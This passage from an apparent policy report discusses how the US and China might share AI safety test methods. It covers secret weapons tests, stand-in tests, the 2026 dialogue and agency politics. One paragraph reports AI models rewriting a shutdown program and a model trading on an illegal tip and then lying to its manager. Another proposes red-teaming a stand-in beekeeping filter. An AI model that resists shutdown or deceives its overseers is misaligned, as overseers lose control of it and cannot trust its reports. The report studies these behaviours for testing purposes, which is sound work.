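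| Summary of results | Conclusions | Nearly everything | Secrecy rules on the findings |
| Warning | A message about one event or ability | That the sender noticed, and would say so | Secrecy rules, and China's limits on sending software flaws abroad |

### Tests that are themselves secret

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to contain some information about how to build one. The marking guide is usually more dangerous to share than the questions. A question such as "Which step in this procedure would fail?" may reveal little, but the guide gives the right answer and explains why.

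Test questions about nuclear weapons are the most restricted. American law treats information on designing these weapons as secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. The government interprets this as covering even a physicist who works it out alone, so writing a good test question on bomb design may create a secret document. Military export rules cover technical data on many other weapons, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. The ordinary export rules control unpublished technology for producing certain pathogens.

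Rules in both countries could make hacking tests hard to send abroad. The June order keeps the American benchmark classified because, as Asia Society explains, a published threshold could reveal something about the government's offensive and defensive operations. Under China's October draft, a hacking test that came with tools for finding software flaws might need a licence, and one that came with malware tools might not be exportable.

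Individually harmless questions can become sensitive as a set. American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. A list of 300 questions about water systems, for example, would show which attacks its writers fear most.

This complicates Asia Society's suggestion that the two countries start with nuclear and biological risks. The politics may be easier for these risks, but the tests are the hardest to share. Sharing methods is more practical, because a developer can learn how to build a filter without seeing the secret questions used to check it. According to the same briefing, other developers are now learning through the Frontier Model Forum how the National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic built their nuclear filter.

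### Harmless stand-ins

Testers can often replace the dangerous subject with a safe one. In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions covered knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, and the group removed anything its reviewers considered sensitive or export-controlled. Che and colleagues used the biology questions in their experiments on removing knowledge from models. A model without the knowledge tested probably couldn't help much in making a weapon, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could help.

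Tests of behaviour avoid the problem more completely because they need no weapons knowledge. To test for loss of control, testers can give a model simple arithmetic, tell it that the computer will shut down before it finishes, and see whether it interferes. Palisade Research, an American group, did this in 2025 and found that some OpenAI models rewrote the shutdown program. To test for deception, Apollo Research put a model in charge of an imaginary investment fund and gave it an illegal tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then lied to its manager about why. Either country could send such a test to the other without revealing anything about its defences.

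Resistance to misuse is harder to test this way, though still possible. A developer could train a filter to block all questions about a harmless topic, such as beekeeping, using the same method and effort as for its nerve agent filter. Foreign testers would then write attacks, and the home institute would run them. If simple tricks got past the beekeeping filter, the nerve agent filter would be suspect too. If the beekeeping filter held, that would be weaker evidence, because the developer may have built the two filters differently. Successful attacks would be sensitive because they might also work on the nerve agent filter, so the institutes would have to agree on who may see them.

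Loss of control is probably the best subject to start with, since the US and Chinese governments both worry about it. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) listed out-of-control agents among the main risks on which they hoped to reach a common understanding at their talks in Shenzhen.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, mainly because general diplomats and White House staff had run them without the agencies that understand or control frontier models.

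The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The US kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called these talks the first AI dialogue and placed them under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

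The presidents approved both ideas at their Washington summit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official statements, which establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The United States promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promises it in November. Neither statement mentions testing models.

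In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would put testing methods on the agenda, at least in the American account, but his reported remark does not cover access to models or the exchange of results. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level talks but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

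Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's objection makes a binding agreement unlikely, but it would not rule out a private exchange of test methods.

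As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an account of a November round or confirmed that it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing that the talks turn next to what developers must do before release. The incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

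The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beijing treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could end the dialogue even if neither side had a complaint about AI.

### Who would have to agree

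An exchange of test methods would need the consent of agencies that seldom work together. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test models are not the ones who can commit their government to an exchange.

On the American side, Bessent leads the talks, but the Treasury has a small staff and little background in AI. CAISI has the most testing experience but no power over releases, and its reports on Chinese models would make it an awkward partner for Beijing. The NSA would want a say on anything about hacking, and the Energy Department on anything nuclear. The State Department's arms-control bureau could claim the subject, and the Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on frontier models generally.

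Just as many agencies are involved in China. The commerce ministry runs the consultations, while the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning agency and the security services also have an interest. Asia Society finds that China has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. CAISI could therefore send a test to Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT and get a competent answer that no ministry had authorised. According to the briefing, the two countries will probably need at least one to two years to build a lasting arrangement.

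A narrow request would involve fewer of these agencies. If the institutes exchanged only a shutdown test with no weapons content, the NSA and the Energy Department would have little reason to object.

### Easier licences for standards work

The exceptions that China's commerce ministry promised in October include automatic licences for work on international standards and easier treatment for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Either might cover material for a shared safety test, though the ministry has not mentioned tests.

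The exception for members would help an institute in a country that joins, but the United States and the United Kingdom do not appear to have joined. Standards work is more promising for them, because American, British and Chinese standards bodies already sit on the joint AI committee of the world's two main standards organisations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. BIS separately exempts some technology shared in such work. But standards take years to write, and anyone can learn how to run a test from a published standard, so the institutes would still need fresh questions.

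### Can results reassure without access?

Sceptics object that a good score reported by a rival is evidence only of what the rival wants a government to believe. They have recent grounds for distrust. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. Officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to accept a Chinese state institute's assurance that a model is safe.

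The history of hotlines is not encouraging either. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the two countries could easily set up an alert system, but asked whether they would use it effectively. He added that it leaves out the companies, which will keep competing. This is a serious gap, because the companies are the first to find out when something goes wrong with a model.

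Supporters answer that the exchange doesn't require trust at the start. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in the same article that the alert system requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts and classes of incident would help them establish facts early in a crisis. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue more from self-interest, saying talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. This argument may persuade Congress, but it will also make Chinese officials careful about what they say.

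Nuclear testing offers the best precedent for building common methods before a political agreement. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how countries could share earthquake recordings and use them to detect underground explosions. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991, so the methods were ready when the politics changed and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996.

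But seismic waves cross borders, so each country could check the other's claims with its own instruments. The nearest equivalent in AI is published weights. If a Chinese institute reported a score for an unreleased open-weight model, CAISI could download the model after launch and rerun the test. After five or six models, it would have a fair idea of whether the institute reports honestly. Beijing can't do the same with closed American models, so it would gain less from the exchange and might reasonably ask for more. CAISI could include an American open-weight model in each round for Chinese testers to check, but an accurate report on that model wouldn't prove that CAISI had been as candid about the closed ones.
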